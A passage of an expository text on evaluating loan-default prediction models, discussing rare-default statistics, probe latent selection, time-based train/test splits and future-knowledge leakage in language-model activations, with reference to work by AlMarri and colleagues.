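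#### Rare defaults

About 80% of the LendingClub loans were fully repaid, so accuracy alone would be misleading. AlMarri and colleagues report the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 0.91 for LightGBM. They treat repayment as the positive class, so random guessing would already score about 0.80. If default were the positive class, guessing would score about 0.20, and the area would measure more directly how well the model finds the loans that lose money.

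Defaults are much rarer in many loan books. If a lender has 5,000 loans and 1% of them default, a test on all of them would contain only 50 defaults, and an AUC of 0.73 would have a standard error of about 0.04. Most of the differences between raw-activation probes and SAE probes in earlier sections are smaller than that.

Selecting latents is also risky with so few defaults, because some latents will separate the two classes well by chance, as in the earlier example of pure noise. A probe on raw activations with a strong L2 penalty avoids this selection, although 50 defaults are few for any method.

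#### Splitting by time

A lender trains a model on past loans and applies it to future ones, so the test set should contain later loans than the training set. AlMarri and colleagues instead randomly split loans issued from 2007 to 2016, a period that includes the financial crisis and the recovery. Both sets therefore contain loans from every year, and the model is never tested on economic conditions it hasn't seen. They removed each loan's issue date, but other inputs can still correlate with the year because interest rates and lending rules change over time.

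With these data, a researcher could train on loans issued up to 2011, choose the settings on loans from 2012 and test on loans from 2013. This also avoids the newest loans with known outcomes, which are not typical. A five-year loan issued in 2016 can have a final outcome by 2018 only if the borrower repaid early or defaulted, whereas older three-year and five-year loans have had time to reach full term. The timing of outcomes also matters for training, because a lender building a model at the start of 2012 would not yet have known how most of its 2011 loans would end.

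Language models add a form of leakage that LightGBM doesn't have. Llama 3.1 was trained on text written long after 2016, including accounts of the financial crisis and of what happened to particular employers and regions. If a loan record includes a date, an address or a company name, the model's activations may reflect events that no lender could have known about at the time. AlMarri and colleagues removed such fields partly to keep the language models from using this outside knowledge. Removing fields works for a table, but a borrower's letter or a loan officer's notes can mention employers and places anywhere. For such text, the safest test uses loans issued after the language model's training data end.
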